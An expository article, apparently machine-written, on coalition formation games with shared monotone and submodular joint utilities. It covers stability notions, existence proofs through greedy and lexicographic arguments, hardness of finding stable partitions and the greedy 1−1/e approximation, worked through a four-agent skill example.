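# Monotone and submodular joint utilities in coalition formation games: which stable partitions exist and how hard they are to find

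## What is a coalition formation game with a joint utility?

A coalition formation game is a mathematical model of how a set of agents, such as people, firms, robots or pieces of software, splits into groups. Each agent belongs to exactly one group, called a coalition or team, and a division of all the agents into disjoint coalitions is called a partition. The aim is to work out which partitions would last if agents were free to leave and regroup. Typical examples are students choosing partners for a class project and founders deciding with whom to start a company.

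In the games treated here, every member of a team receives the same utility, and no team may exceed a fixed size. The utility never falls when someone joins, and each newcomer adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one. Papers often make these assumptions together, but they are logically separate and have quite different consequences.

### One list for everybody

Let N be the set of n agents. A coalition C is any non-empty subset of N. In a hedonic game, each agent ranks the coalitions that contain her and does not care how the other agents are partitioned. *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) describes this as ignoring all dependence between coalitions. This restriction means a hedonic game cannot express, for example, that two firms competing for the same customers each care how the other is staffed.

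The agents' preferences in a hedonic game may not fit a single common ranking of coalitions. Aziz and Savani give an example with three agents, all of whom like pairs best, being alone next and the group of three least. Agent 1 would rather pair with 2 than with 3, agent 2 with 3 than with 1, and agent 3 with 1 than with 2. A common ranking would have to place {1,2} above {1,3} for agent 1, {1,3} above {2,3} for agent 3, and {2,3} above {1,2} for agent 2, which is impossible because these requirements form a cycle.

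The common ranking property rules out such circles by assumption. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (Suksompong, 2018) defines it as the existence of a function w on coalitions such that, for every agent i and any two coalitions C and D that contain i, agent i likes C at least as much as D exactly when w(C) ≥ w(D). All agents then share one ranking of coalitions, and each considers only the coalitions that include her.

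Here that function is the joint utility U. Every member of a coalition C receives U(C), and U of the empty set is 0. In a partition π, agent i's utility is u_i(π) = U(π(i)), where π(i) is the coalition containing i. *On Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property* (Caskurlu and Kizilkaya, 2022) therefore defines a game simply as a pair (N, U), with U non-negative, and gives the example of a class project in which every student in a group gets the same grade. Members do not split the joint utility, so if a team of four has joint utility 6, each member receives 6 rather than 1.5, for a total of 24.

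### Monotone, submodular, and capped

A joint utility is monotone if adding a member never lowers it:

U(C ∪ {i}) ≥ U(C) for every coalition C and every agent i outside it.

It is submodular if an agent adds at least as much to a smaller coalition as to any larger one that contains it:

U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) ≥ U(T ∪ {i}) − U(T) whenever S is a subset of T and i is outside T.

The difference U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) is the marginal contribution of i to S. Submodularity, or diminishing returns, means that this contribution never increases as S grows. Each member therefore adds at most her solo utility when she joins a team, so a team's utility is at most the sum of its members' solo utilities.

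Monotonicity on its own makes the game trivial. If extra members never hurt, then U(N) ≥ U(C) for every coalition C, so the coalition of all agents gives each of them the most she could get anywhere, and nobody has a reason to leave. Caskurlu and Eser (2025), in *(Submodular) Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property*, give this reason for limiting coalition size when the utility is monotone. The size cap κ is the largest number of agents that one coalition may hold. When κ is below n, the game is no longer trivial because agents compete for limited places beside the most useful partners.

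Size caps also occur in practice. Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, mention coursework groups, shared offices and youth hiking expeditions whose rules require groups of four to seven. Some of these settings also have a minimum size, but the games here have only a maximum, so an agent is always allowed to be alone.

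The cap is best treated as a rule about which teams may form, separate from U. Setting U(C) = 0 for every oversized team instead would make U neither monotone nor submodular. Monotonicity would fail because adding one member to a full team would reduce its utility to zero. Submodularity would fail because that member's contribution would be negative in a full team but zero in a team already over the limit, and so larger in the larger coalition.

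### Hedonic expertise games, and an example with four agents

The model behind much of this subject comes from Caskurlu, Kizilkaya and Ozen, in *Hedonic Expertise Games* (2020). There is a set of skills, and each agent i has a level e_i(s) ≥ 0 in each skill s. A team is as good at a skill as its best member is, and its joint utility is the sum of those best levels:

U(C) = Σ_s max { e_i(s) : i in C }.

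For a single skill, a newcomer who beats the team's current best level raises the value by the difference, and any other newcomer leaves it unchanged. The value therefore never falls, so it is monotone. It is also submodular, because a larger team's best level is at least as high as that of any smaller team inside it, so the same newcomer adds no more to the larger team than to the smaller one. Summing over the skills preserves both properties.

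The running example is the following four-agent game. Skill levels are 0 or 1, so a team is worth the number of different skills it covers. Agent A has skills 1, 2, 3 and 4. Agent B has 1, 2 and 5, agent C has 3, 4 and 6, and agent D has only skill 1. Teams can have at most κ = 2 agents, so the possible teams are four singletons and six pairs.

| | alone | with A | with B | with C | with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
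| A | 4 | – | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 5 | – | 6 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 6 | – | 4 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | – |

The table is symmetric because both members of a pair get the same number. It also shows diminishing returns. Agent B adds 3 to the empty coalition because she has three skills. She adds only 1 to A, raising the value from 4 to 5, because A already has skills 1 and 2. She adds the full 3 to C because they have no skills in common. A has the highest value alone, but the best pair is {B, C}, which covers all six skills.

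Without the cap all four agents would sit together and receive 6 each. With it, at most two of them can.

### Where the model comes from

Hedonic games go back to *Hedonic Coalitions* (Drèze and Greenberg, 1980), in which agents care about both the goods they consume and the coalition they belong to. Coalitions are stable in this model when no individual has both the incentive and the opportunity to change coalitions. Later work mostly dropped the goods and kept the preferences over coalitions.

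The shared utility has a separate origin, in the economics of firms. Farrell and Scotchmer (1988), in *Partnerships*, studied coalitions that divide their output equally. Castañeda Álvarez (2021), in *Coalition Formation with Heterogeneous Agents*, sets out the details. Each agent has an ability x_i, and a partnership S produces the sum of its members' abilities times a factor t(|S|) that grows with its size. Each partner takes home

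t(|S|) · (Σ x_i) / |S|.

This amount is the same for all partners, so it serves as a joint utility and the common ranking property holds. But it need not be monotone. Suppose one partner has ability 10 and another has ability 2, and working as a pair multiplies their output by 1.2. Alone, the abler partner earns 10. Together they produce 14.4, and she earns 7.2. Because equal sharing means a weak partner can lower an able partner's earnings, able people have a reason to keep their firms small even without a cap on firm size.

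*Hedonic Expertise Games* added monotonicity and submodularity to the shared utility. Caskurlu and Eser attribute the wider class, in which U is monotone but otherwise arbitrary, to the same line of work. Their own games keep submodularity but drop monotonicity and, with it, the cap. One of their examples has three agents, with U({1}) = U({2}) = 2 and U({1,2}) = 3. When agent 3 joins the pair, its utility drops from 3 to 1. Her contribution is 0 to the empty set, −1 to agent 1 and −2 to the pair, so it decreases as the coalition grows, as submodularity requires.

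A utility can be monotone without being submodular. In the running example, suppose a team covering k skills were worth 2^k − 1 instead of k. Then B would add 7 to an empty team but 16 to a team consisting of A, raising its value from 15 to 31. Nobody's ranking of the teams would change, because a team that covers more skills than another would still be above it on the common list.

Monotonicity therefore depends only on the order of teams in the list, while submodularity also depends on their numerical values. If a stability notion depends only on who prefers what, changing the teams' values from k to 2^k − 1 doesn't change which partitions are stable. It can change total utility and which partitions are approximately stable.

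### When does a partition hold together?

In the running example, the partition {A,B}, {C,D} gives A and B a utility of 5 each and C and D a utility of 4 each. Whether this partition is stable depends on which moves the agents can make.

Suppose first that any group of agents may leave their coalitions together to form a new one of size at most κ. Such a group is a blocking coalition if every member would be strictly better off in it than she is now. A partition is core stable if it has no blocking coalition. Here B and C get 5 and 4 but would each get 6 together, so {B,C} blocks the partition and it is not core stable. No other pair blocks it. C would also gain by forming a pair with A, but A would stay at 5, so {A,C} does not block.

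Regrouping takes effort, so agents may not bother for a small improvement. For a number α of at most 1, a partition is α-approximately core stable if no possible coalition has a utility that, multiplied by α, exceeds the current utility of every member. Setting α = 1 gives core stability. In the example, {B,C} has utility 6 and its members currently have 5 and 4, so 6α exceeds both only when α is above 5/6. The partition is therefore 5/6-approximately core stable, which means no group can raise the utility of all its members by more than a factor of 1.2.

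Forming a new coalition from members of several old ones takes coordination, and the remaining stability concepts consider one agent moving at a time. She may join an existing coalition that isn't full or form one by herself. Bullinger and colleagues also bar agents from joining full coalitions. Because their coalitions have a minimum size, they must also decide whether an agent may leave one that would then be too small.

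A partition is Nash stable if no agent gains by such a move, whether or not the other agents would approve. In symbols, U(π(i)) ≥ U(T ∪ {i}) for every agent i and every T that is either empty or another coalition of π with fewer than κ members. Both teams in {A,B}, {C,D} are full, so an agent can only leave to be alone. A would then get 4, B and C would each get 3, and D would get 1. Each agent would lose by leaving, so the partition is Nash stable, even though B and C would both gain if they left together to form a new team.

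A partition is individually stable if no single agent can gain by a move that harms no one in the coalition she joins. It is contractually individually stable if no single agent can gain by a move that harms no one in either the coalition she joins or the one she leaves. The partition {A,B}, {C,D} meets both conditions because no agent can gain by moving.

The stability concepts give different results if the cap κ is raised to 3. C can then join A and B, which raises her utility from 4 to 6 and theirs from 5 to 6, so the partition is neither Nash stable nor individually stable. However, D's utility would drop from 4 to 1, so D would veto the move. The partner left behind would also lose utility and veto each of the other profitable moves (D joining A and B, or B joining C and D). The partition is therefore still contractually individually stable.

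Two further concepts concern the quality of a partition rather than its resistance to moves. A partition is Pareto optimal if no other partition makes some agent better off and none worse off. With κ = 2 again, the partition {A,B}, {C,D} is Pareto optimal. A partition that makes no agent worse off must keep both A and B at 5 or more, which only the pairs {A,B}, {A,C} and {B,C} can do. Since A and B cannot both be paired with C, they must be paired with each other. C and D then do best as a pair, as they already are.

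Social welfare is the sum of all agents' utilities, Σ u_i(π). The partition {A,B}, {C,D} has social welfare 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 = 18, while {B,C}, {A,D} has 6 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 20, the highest total possible in this game. The first partition is still Pareto optimal, because switching to the second would lower A's utility from 5 to 4.

Two ratios measure how much stability can reduce welfare. The price of anarchy of a class of games is the largest ratio, over all games in the class, of the best achievable total to the total in the worst stable outcome. The price of stability uses the best stable outcome instead of the worst. Both depend on the stability concept. With Nash stability and κ = 2, the stable partitions of the running example are the three ways of forming two pairs, with totals of 20, 18 and 16, so the ratios for this one game are 20/16 = 1.25 and 20/20 = 1.

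### Which concepts imply which

Nash stability implies individual stability, which implies contractual individual stability, because each successive notion allows fewer deviations. Bullinger and colleagues confirm that these implications still hold when coalition sizes are limited. Pareto optimality also implies contractual individual stability. Agents in a hedonic game care only about their own coalition, so a move that benefits the mover and harms nobody in either coalition is a Pareto improvement. A partition with the highest social welfare is always Pareto optimal, because any Pareto improvement would raise total welfare.

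Suksompong notes that neither Nash stability nor core stability implies the other, and the running example shows this. The partition {A,B}, {C,D} is Nash stable but not core stable. The partition {B,C}, {A}, {D}, where B and C have 6, A has 4 and D has 1, is core stable but not Nash stable. It is core stable because no coalition gives B or C more than 6, and A would not gain from forming {A,D}, which is worth 4. But D can join A and go from 1 to 4 without making anyone worse off, so the partition is not Nash stable, individually stable or contractually individually stable. It is not Pareto optimal either. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya use even smaller games to show that core stability and Pareto optimality do not imply each other.

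The weakness of this definition of blocking is that it requires every member to strictly prefer the new coalition. A is indifferent, so {A,D} does not block, even though D wants to form a coalition with A.

When U is monotone, Nash stability and individual stability are equivalent, whether or not U is submodular. Their definitions differ only in that individual stability lets the members of a coalition veto a newcomer. If agent i joins a coalition T, each member's utility goes from U(T) to U(T ∪ {i}), which is at least as high, so no member has reason to object. If she leaves to be alone, no one can veto the move. Without monotonicity the equivalence can fail, as in a two-agent game from Caskurlu and Kizilkaya with U({1}) = 1, U({1,2}) = 2 and U({2}) = 3. When both agents are alone, agent 1 would gain by joining agent 2, but agent 2 would lose and so would veto the move. The partition is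 therefore individually stable but not Nash stable.

### Measuring how hard a partition is to find

The theory uses terms from computer science to describe how hard it is to find a stable partition, which is a separate question from whether one exists. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the size of the input, which is the standard way to formalize "feasible". NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. The class coNP is defined like NP, but with checkable proofs for no answers. Whether a given partition is core stable is a coNP question, because a single blocking coalition proves that it is not, whereas proving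 that it is seems to require ruling out every coalition.

PLS, short for polynomial local search, is a class of problems in which each candidate solution has a score and a set of neighbours, and the task is to find a candidate that no neighbour beats. For any candidate, one can confirm in polynomial time that it is such a local optimum or find a better neighbour. Since there are finitely many candidates, a local optimum must exist, and repeatedly moving to a better neighbour eventually reaches one, but this may take exponentially many steps. The hardest problems in PLS are called PLS-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in the class.

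All of this is relative to the size of the input. A full description of U lists 2^n − 1 values, one for each coalition, which is more than a billion numbers for 30 agents. *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (Woeginger, 2012) points out that if the input is this complete list, checking a partition for blocking coalitions takes polynomial time merely because reading through the list does. The same check can be hard when the description is short.

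Researchers have several ways to shorten the list of coalition values. One is to set a small cap on coalition size, since 30 agents form only 4,525 coalitions of three or fewer. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya leave out every coalition worth less than one of its members would get alone, because that member would leave. This doesn't shorten the list when the utility is monotone, because every coalition is then worth at least as much as any of its members alone. A hedonic expertise game needs only a table of agents and their skills, which is enough to compute the value of any coalition.

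When a utility has no compact formula, algorithms usually access it through value queries. In each query, the algorithm names one coalition and receives its value, and the number of queries is counted. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a single query can require substantial computation. Its agents train machine-learning models in groups, and finding a group's value may require training and validating a model for that group. Counting queries also has a theoretical advantage. If every algorithm needs exponentially many queries, the obstacle is missing information, which would remain even if P equaled NP.

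## Which stable partitions must exist, and which assumption secures each?

### Form the best team, remove it, repeat

The simplest way to find a stable partition requires only that all agents rank coalitions by the same list. A greedy procedure makes the allowed coalition with the highest joint utility a team, removes its members, and repeats with the remaining agents until nobody is left. Farrell and Scotchmer proved that partnerships that share their output equally always have a core stable partition, and this procedure finds one for any joint utility.

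T₁, T₂ and so on are the teams in the order they form. Members of T₁ already have the highest utility that any allowed coalition offers, so none of them can gain by deviating, and no blocking coalition can include them. Any blocking coalition must therefore consist of agents who remained after T₁ formed. T₂ was the best coalition those agents could form, so no blocking coalition can include its members either. The same reasoning applies to each later team in turn, so no blocking coalition exists.

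The argument needs neither monotonicity nor submodularity. It still holds if coalition size is capped, because the cap only rules out some coalitions, and any agent left over can form a coalition alone. A minimum size could break the argument, since the procedure might end with too few agents to form a permitted coalition.

The way the procedure breaks ties can affect whether the resulting partition is individually stable. In the running example with κ = 2, the procedure starts with {B,C}, which is worth 6. A and D remain, and {A} and {A,D} are both worth 4. Choosing {A} leads to {B,C}, {A}, {D}, which is core stable but not individually stable, because D wants to join A, as shown earlier. Suksompong always chooses a largest coalition among those that tie for best, and proves that the resulting partition is both core stable and individually stable.

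An agent cannot gain by leaving her team to be alone or to join a team that formed later, because her own team was the best one available when it formed. Suppose instead that she wants to join an earlier team T that has room. The enlarged team was available when T formed, but the procedure chose T. A tie would have gone to the enlarged team because it is larger, so the enlarged team must be worth strictly less than T. The members of T would therefore lose by admitting her, and they veto the move.

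If no two coalitions have the same utility, the core stable partition is unique. Every core stable partition must then contain T₁, because otherwise all members of T₁ would have less than U(T₁) and would leave to form it. Given T₁, the partition must also contain T₂ for the same reason, and so on. Farrell and Scotchmer therefore describe the core partition as generically unique.

Such coincidences are common when utilities count skills, and they can make the greedy procedure wasteful. Suppose four agents form pairs and there are three skills, x, y and z. Agent 1 has x, agent 2 has y and z, agent 3 has x and y, and agent 4 has z. The pairs {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4} each cover all three skills, while every other pair covers two. If the procedure starts with {2,3}, agents 1 and 4 form the remaining pair and get a utility of only 2 each. If it starts with {1,2}, the remaining pair is {3,4} and all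 four agents get 3. The first outcome is core stable and individually stable but not Pareto optimal. Suksompong's rule cannot prevent it, because the tied coalitions all have the same size.

### A list that every deviation raises

Caskurlu and Kizilkaya use a different method to obtain Pareto optimality as well. For each partition π, let ψ(π) be the list of all n agents' utilities from highest to lowest. Where two lists first differ, the one with the larger entry ranks higher, so (6,1,1) ranks above (5,5,5). They claim that a partition with the highest-ranking list is Pareto optimal, core stable and individually stable.

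The proof comes down to one observation about what happens when agents regroup:

**The list rises whenever some agent gains and ends up with more than any of the losers had before.**

Let v be the highest utility that any loser had before the change. Every agent who had more than v keeps at least what she had, so no entry above v falls. The agent who gains ends up above v, so she either raises an entry that was already above v or adds a new one there. Therefore, at the first position where the old and new lists differ, the new list has the larger entry. If nobody loses, the same conclusion holds because no entry falls and at least one rises.

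It remains to check that each kind of deviation meets this condition.

- **A Pareto improvement.** Nobody loses and somebody gains.
- **A blocking coalition S.** The only possible losers are teammates whom the members of S leave behind. Each of them had the same utility as the member of S who left her team, and that member left for something strictly better. Everyone in S therefore ends up with more than any loser had.
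- **A move that individual stability rules out.** Only the mover's former teammates can lose. They had exactly what she had, and she now has more.

There are finitely many partitions, so at least one has the highest-ranking list. None of these deviations is possible from that partition, because any of them would produce a higher-ranking list. The proof still works with a size cap, because the teams that people leave only shrink and so stay within the cap.

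The argument depends on all members of a team sharing the same utility. If they value the team differently, an agent who stays behind may have had a much higher utility than the one who left, and her loss can move the list down in the ordering.

In the running example, the partition {A,B}, {C,D} has the list (5,5,4,4). When B and C leave to form a pair, A and D are alone, and the list becomes (6,6,4,1). This list is higher because its first entry is 6 rather than 5, even though D's utility has dropped from 4 to 1 and total utility from 18 to 17. D then joins A, and the list becomes (6,6,4,4). No partition has a higher list, because only {B,C} gives anyone 6, and A and D can then do no better than pair up.

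Each of these deviations raises the list, so agents who keep making them never return to an earlier partition. They must eventually stop, whatever order they move in, though it may take a very long time.

Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2009), in *Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property*, use a similar list for congestion games, in which players choose resources such as network links. In one class of these games, each player's cost is that of the most expensive resource she uses. They sort the players' costs from highest to lowest and prove that the list falls whenever a group makes a move that benefits every member. Their list starts with the worst-off player, so the lowest-ranking list minimizes the largest cost. With utilities, the list starts with the best-off agents, so the selected partition gives priority to the strongest team, and the weaker agents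 do the best they can with what remains.

Harks and colleagues also replace the list with a single number by raising each entry to a large power M and adding the results. A high power gives the largest entries more weight, as the dictionary order does. This also works for utilities. In the running example, squares are enough, because the sums of squares for the three partitions above rise from 82 to 89 to 104, whereas the plain totals fall from 18 to 17 before rising to 20.

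### Why a shared utility does not secure Nash stability

If a team cannot veto newcomers, a shared utility alone does not guarantee a stable partition. The earlier two-agent game, with U({1}) = 1, U({1,2}) = 2 and U({2}) = 3, has no Nash stable partition. When the agents are apart, agent 1 gains by joining agent 2, and when they are together, agent 2 gains by leaving.

Caskurlu and Kizilkaya call this the stalker game. *Stability in Random Hedonic Games* (2024) calls the same pattern run-and-chase and presents it as a standard illustration of how demanding Nash stability is, even with two agents.

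The earlier proof fails here because the list falls from (3,1) to (2,2) when agent 1 joins agent 2. This time, the agent who receives the newcomer loses utility, and her old utility need not be related to the newcomer's old utility.

This game is submodular because each agent adds less to the other agent than to the empty coalition. Agent 1 adds 1 to the empty coalition and −1 to agent 2, while agent 2 adds 3 to the empty coalition and 1 to agent 1. Submodularity alone therefore does not guarantee a Nash stable partition. The game is not monotone, because agent 1 lowers the utility of agent 2's coalition by joining it.

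Suksompong gives a three-agent game with the same problem, in which the common ranking from best to worst is {1,2}, {1}, {2}, {1,2,3}, {1,3}, {2,3}, {3}. Agent 3 prefers any team to being alone, but she makes every team she joins worse. So she joins somebody whenever she is alone, and then at least one of her teammates leaves because he would rather be alone.

Suksompong also proves that a Nash stable partition exists whenever the shared utility depends only on the size of the team, even if it does not rise with size. Let f(k) be the utility of a team of k agents. His proof assigns each partition a score, which for these games amounts to adding up f(1) + f(2) + … + f(k) for each team of size k and summing over the teams. When an agent leaves a team of size a to join one of size b, the score changes by f(b+1) − f(a), which is also the change in her utility. No agent can gain by moving from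 a partition with the highest score, so that partition is Nash stable.

However, that partition need not be core stable. Suppose three agents have f(1) = 2, f(2) = 4 and f(3) = 3, with no size cap. If all three are together, each gets 3 and would get only 2 alone, so the partition is Nash stable. But any two of them could leave and get 4 each, so it is not core stable. If two are together and one is alone, no group can block, but the lone agent gains by joining the pair. If all are alone, any two gain by pairing up. The game has one Nash stable partition and three core stable ones, but none that is both. It is also submodular, since successive members add 2, 2 and −1.

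### Monotonicity secures all three properties at once

*Hedonic Expertise Games* proves that when joint utilities are monotone and submodular and team size is capped, every game has a partition that is Nash stable, core stable and Pareto optimal at the same time. The proof uses the same list of utilities. Blocking coalitions and Pareto improvements are already known to raise it, so it remains to show that every profitable move by a single agent does too, even when nobody can veto the move. The steps of this key lemma rely on different assumptions.

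1. Agent i moves from her team π(i) to another team T because U(T ∪ {i}) > U(π(i)). T has fewer than κ members, and π(i) only gets smaller, so the new partition respects the size cap.
2. Agents outside these two teams keep the same teammates and therefore the same utility. This holds in any hedonic game.
3. The members of T go from U(T) to U(T ∪ {i}), which is at least as high. This step uses monotonicity.
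4. Only i's former teammates can lose. Each of them had U(π(i)), exactly what i had. This step uses the shared utility.
5. Agent i now has more than U(π(i)), and so more than any loser had before. The list therefore rises.

An agent i who leaves to be alone cannot gain, because monotonicity also implies that U({i}) is at most U(π(i)). The published proof uses the same assumptions, but it places i ahead of her teammates in the list and shows that her rise comes before any teammate's fall.

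No step of the proof uses submodularity, so the theorem holds for every monotone joint utility. It also follows from Caskurlu and Kizilkaya's result for shared utilities, because Nash stability and individual stability are equivalent when the utility is monotone. For the same reason, Suksompong's version of the greedy procedure gives a partition that is both core stable and Nash stable in a monotone game. That partition may not be Pareto optimal, as in the game with skills x, y and z.

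Another reason submodularity makes so little difference is that exact stability and Pareto optimality depend only on how U ranks the coalitions, and submodularity barely restricts that ranking. If each new member strictly raises a coalition's utility, we can list the distinct values of U from lowest to highest, starting with 0 for the empty set, and replace them with 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, halving the step each time. The new utility is submodular and ranks the coalitions in the same order.

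To check this, take a coalition S inside a larger coalition T. Adding an agent to S raises its value by at least the step just above S. T ranks above S, so adding her to T can raise its value only by steps further up, which together are smaller than the step just above S. Every strictly monotone game therefore has a submodular counterpart with the same stable partitions. The lemma also covers games in which some members add nothing, although submodularity does exclude certain rankings there, because an agent who adds nothing to a coalition must also add nothing to any larger coalition that contains it.

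### Groups that move in several directions

Karakaya (2011), in *Hedonic coalition formation games*, introduced strong Nash stability. This notion is stronger than core stability and Nash stability, and it covers swaps between two agents, which neither of those directly addresses. A partition is strongly Nash stable if no group of agents can move simultaneously, each to an existing or new team, so that all of them gain.

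Strong Nash stability implies both core stability and Nash stability, but Aziz and Brandl (2012), in *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, show that the two together do not imply it in general. Their example is a game with four agents, each of whom finds two of the others acceptable as partners. In the partition {1,2}, {3,4}, agent 2 would rather be with 3, and agent 4 would rather be with 1. Agents 1 and 3 prefer their current partners, so neither {2,3} nor {1,4} blocks, but 2 and 4 both gain by swapping places. After that swap, agents 1 and 3 would both gain by swapping. The preferences are cyclic, so no common ranking can represent them.

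This gap disappears when the utility is shared and monotone. Suppose a partition is core stable and Nash stable, but some group could rearrange itself so that every mover gains. Let X be a team with the highest utility among the new teams that contain a mover. If every member of X gained, X would be a blocking coalition, so some member j does not gain. Then j's old team had utility at least U(X).

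No mover can have come from j's old team, because she would now have more than that team was worth, and therefore more than U(X), the most any mover gets. So j's old team is still together inside X, and at least one mover has joined it. By monotonicity, this mover could have joined it by herself and received at least what it was already worth. That is at least U(X), which is more than she had before, contradicting Nash stability.

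The partition in the existence theorem is therefore also strongly Nash stable. No group of agents can all gain by moving at the same time, whether they swap coalitions or regroup in some other way.

### What monotone submodular games may still lack

A partition is perfect if every agent is in a coalition she likes at least as much as any other she could belong to. *Hedonic Expertise Games* notes that such a partition may not exist, and the running example with κ = 2 has none. B and C each get their highest utility, 6, by pairing with each other. A gets her highest utility, 5, by pairing with either B or C, but she can have neither if they pair with each other.

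The strict core, the set of partitions that no coalition weakly blocks, may also be empty. A coalition weakly blocks a partition if at least one of its members would be better off in the coalition and none would be worse off, whatever happens to people outside the coalition.

With a size cap, the strict core can be empty even when the utility is monotone and submodular. In a game with three agents, U(S) = |S| and size cap κ = 2, each member adds exactly 1 to any team, so the utility has both properties. If all three agents are alone, any two gain by pairing up. Otherwise, two agents are together with a utility of 2 each, and the third is alone with 1. If the pair is {1,2}, agent 3 would gain by forming {2,3} and agent 2 would still have 2, so {2,3} weakly blocks. The same argument applies to any other pair, so the strict core is empty. However, {1,2}, {3} is core stable, Nash stable and Pareto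 optimal. Suksompong gives a similar game without a size cap, in which pairs are worth 1 and all other coalitions 0, but its utility is not monotone.

In this example, agent 2 has to leave agent 1 without gaining anything. *On top coalitions, common rankings, and semistrict core stability* (Dimitrov, 2005) defines an intermediate notion, the semistrict core, which disregards such deviations. As with weak blocking, nobody in the deviating group may lose. In addition, each old team that supplies members to the group must supply at least one who strictly gains. The semistrict core consists of the partitions that admit no deviation meeting both conditions. The move to {2,3} does not qualify, because agent 2 is the only member from {1,2} and she gains nothing.

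Dimitrov proves that the core and the semistrict core are identical when agents share a common ranking. Suppose a group X could deviate from a core stable partition in the semistrict sense. Since X does not block the partition, at least one of its members is indifferent, so her old team and X have the same utility. Everyone else who left that team for X is then indifferent too, but the definition of a semistrict deviation requires at least one of them to gain.

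The strict core can therefore be empty only because of ties. If no two coalitions have the same utility, no agent is indifferent between two coalitions, so the core and the strict core coincide. In the three-agent example, raising U({1,2}) from 2 to 2.01 makes {1,2}, {3} strictly core stable, because agent 2 now strictly prefers to stay with agent 1.

The table shows what each combination of assumptions guarantees when there is a size cap. In each case, at least one partition has all the listed properties at once.

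| Joint utility | Guaranteed in one partition | May not exist | Example of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Core stability, individual stability, Pareto optimality | A Nash stable partition | Two agents, with U({1}) = 1, U({1,2}) = 2, U({2}) = 3 |
| Shared and submodular | Core stability, individual stability, Pareto optimality | A Nash stable partition | The same two-agent game |
| Shared and monotone | Core stability, Nash stability, Pareto optimality | A perfect partition; a strictly core stable partition | The running example; three agents with U(S) = \|S\| and κ = 2 |
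| Shared, monotone and submodular | Core stability, Nash stability, Pareto optimality | A perfect partition; a strictly core stable partition | The same two games |

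## How hard is it to find a partition that no group wants to leave?

Repeatedly forming the best allowed team from the remaining players always produces a core stable partition. The running time depends on how the game is given as input.

### Coalition lists and skill tables

Suppose the input is a list of all the coalitions that could form, with the joint utility of each. The procedure scans the list for the highest utility, forms that team, crosses out every coalition that contains one of its members, and scans again. Each round forms a team, so n players need at most n rounds, and the work is at most about n times the length of the list. Caskurlu and Kizilkaya conclude that a core stable and individually stable partition can be found in polynomial time, although also requiring Pareto optimality makes the problem NP-hard even with a list.

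The running time is polynomial in the length of the list of allowed coalitions but exponential in the number of agents. With 30 agents and at most 10 per coalition, the list has about 53 million entries.

A skill table is far shorter, with 600 entries for 30 agents and 20 skills. A polynomial-time algorithm must now finish within a fixed power of the table's size, which is too little time to check every coalition in a large game. The procedure is the same as before, but its first step, finding a team of at most κ agents with the highest joint utility, is now difficult in itself. Monotonicity helps only a little. It guarantees that some full team is among the best, so smaller teams can be skipped, but 30 million of the 53 million coalitions have the full ten members.

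### Every stable partition contains a best team

Every core stable partition contains a best team, because otherwise the members of a best team would all leave to form it. Any algorithm that finds a core stable partition therefore also finds a best team, even if it wasn't designed to.

The same connection holds for approximations. A team is α-approximately best among a set of agents if its joint utility is at least α times the highest that any allowed team of those agents can reach.

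**Lemma.** Take any joint utility, any size cap and any α with 0 < α ≤ 1.

- **From teams to partitions.** If each team, when it forms, is α-approximately best among the agents who remain, the resulting partition is α-approximately core stable.
- **From partitions to teams.** In an α-approximately core stable partition, the team with the highest joint utility is α-approximately best among all agents.

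To prove the first statement, take any allowed coalition C and consider the moment just before the first of its members joins a team. All of C is still available, so C could form. The team T that forms next includes some member i of C, and U(T) ≥ α·U(C) because T is α-approximately best. Agent i therefore ends up with at least α·U(C), so no allowed coalition has a utility that, multiplied by α, exceeds what each of its members has.

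For the second statement, let C* be a best team. The partition is α-approximately core stable, so at least one member of C* has utility at least α·U(C*). Her utility is the joint utility of her team in the partition, so the partition contains a team worth at least α·U(C*).

*Hedonic Expertise Games* uses both arguments for games with skills. Both require the shared utility, which lets us infer a member's utility from the value of her team and vice versa, but neither requires monotonicity or submodularity.

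By the lemma, the two problems are equally hard in any class of games that is closed under removing agents. Expertise games form such a class, since removing an agent deletes a row of the table. Running an algorithm for α-approximately best teams at most n times gives an α-approximately core stable partition. Conversely, we can run an algorithm for such partitions once and take the best team in its output, which is an α-approximately best team. This leaves a long-studied optimization problem for which submodularity matters: choose at most κ items to maximize a function of the chosen set.

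### Building a team one agent at a time

A simple way to build a good team is to start with an empty team and keep adding the agent who raises the joint utility most, until the team has κ members or no agents are left. Like the procedure in the existence proof, this method is greedy, but it chooses one agent at a time rather than a whole team. *Hedonic Expertise Games* combines the two by building a team agent by agent, removing its members, and repeating with the remaining agents.

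The method needs only n(n + 1)/2 value queries for n agents. Each time it places an agent, it makes one query for each agent who does not yet have a team, so the first placement takes n queries, the second n − 1, and so on. For 30 agents, the total is 465 queries, regardless of the cap.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that if the utility is monotone and submodular, a team built this way is worth at least 1 − 1/e (about 0.632) times as much as the best team. The proof compares the growing team with a best team C* at every step. Let G_t be the greedy team after t agents have joined, so G_0 is empty.

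1. Imagine adding all the members of C* to G_t. The combined group may be larger than κ, but U still gives it a value, and by monotonicity this value is at least U(C*).
2. Let the members of C* join one after another. By submodularity, each of them adds at most what she would add if she joined G_t by herself.
3. None of them would add more to G_t than the agent whom the greedy method picks next, and there are at most κ of them. Together they therefore add at most κ times the next greedy gain.

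Putting these steps together gives

U(C*) − U(G_t) ≤ κ · [U(G_{t+1}) − U(G_t)].

The left side is the gap between the greedy team and the best one. Each new agent closes at least a fraction 1/κ of it, so at most 1 − 1/κ of the gap remains. At the start the gap is U(C*), because the empty team is worth 0. After κ agents it is at most (1 − 1/κ)^κ · U(C*), and therefore

U(G_κ) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/κ)^κ] · U(C*).

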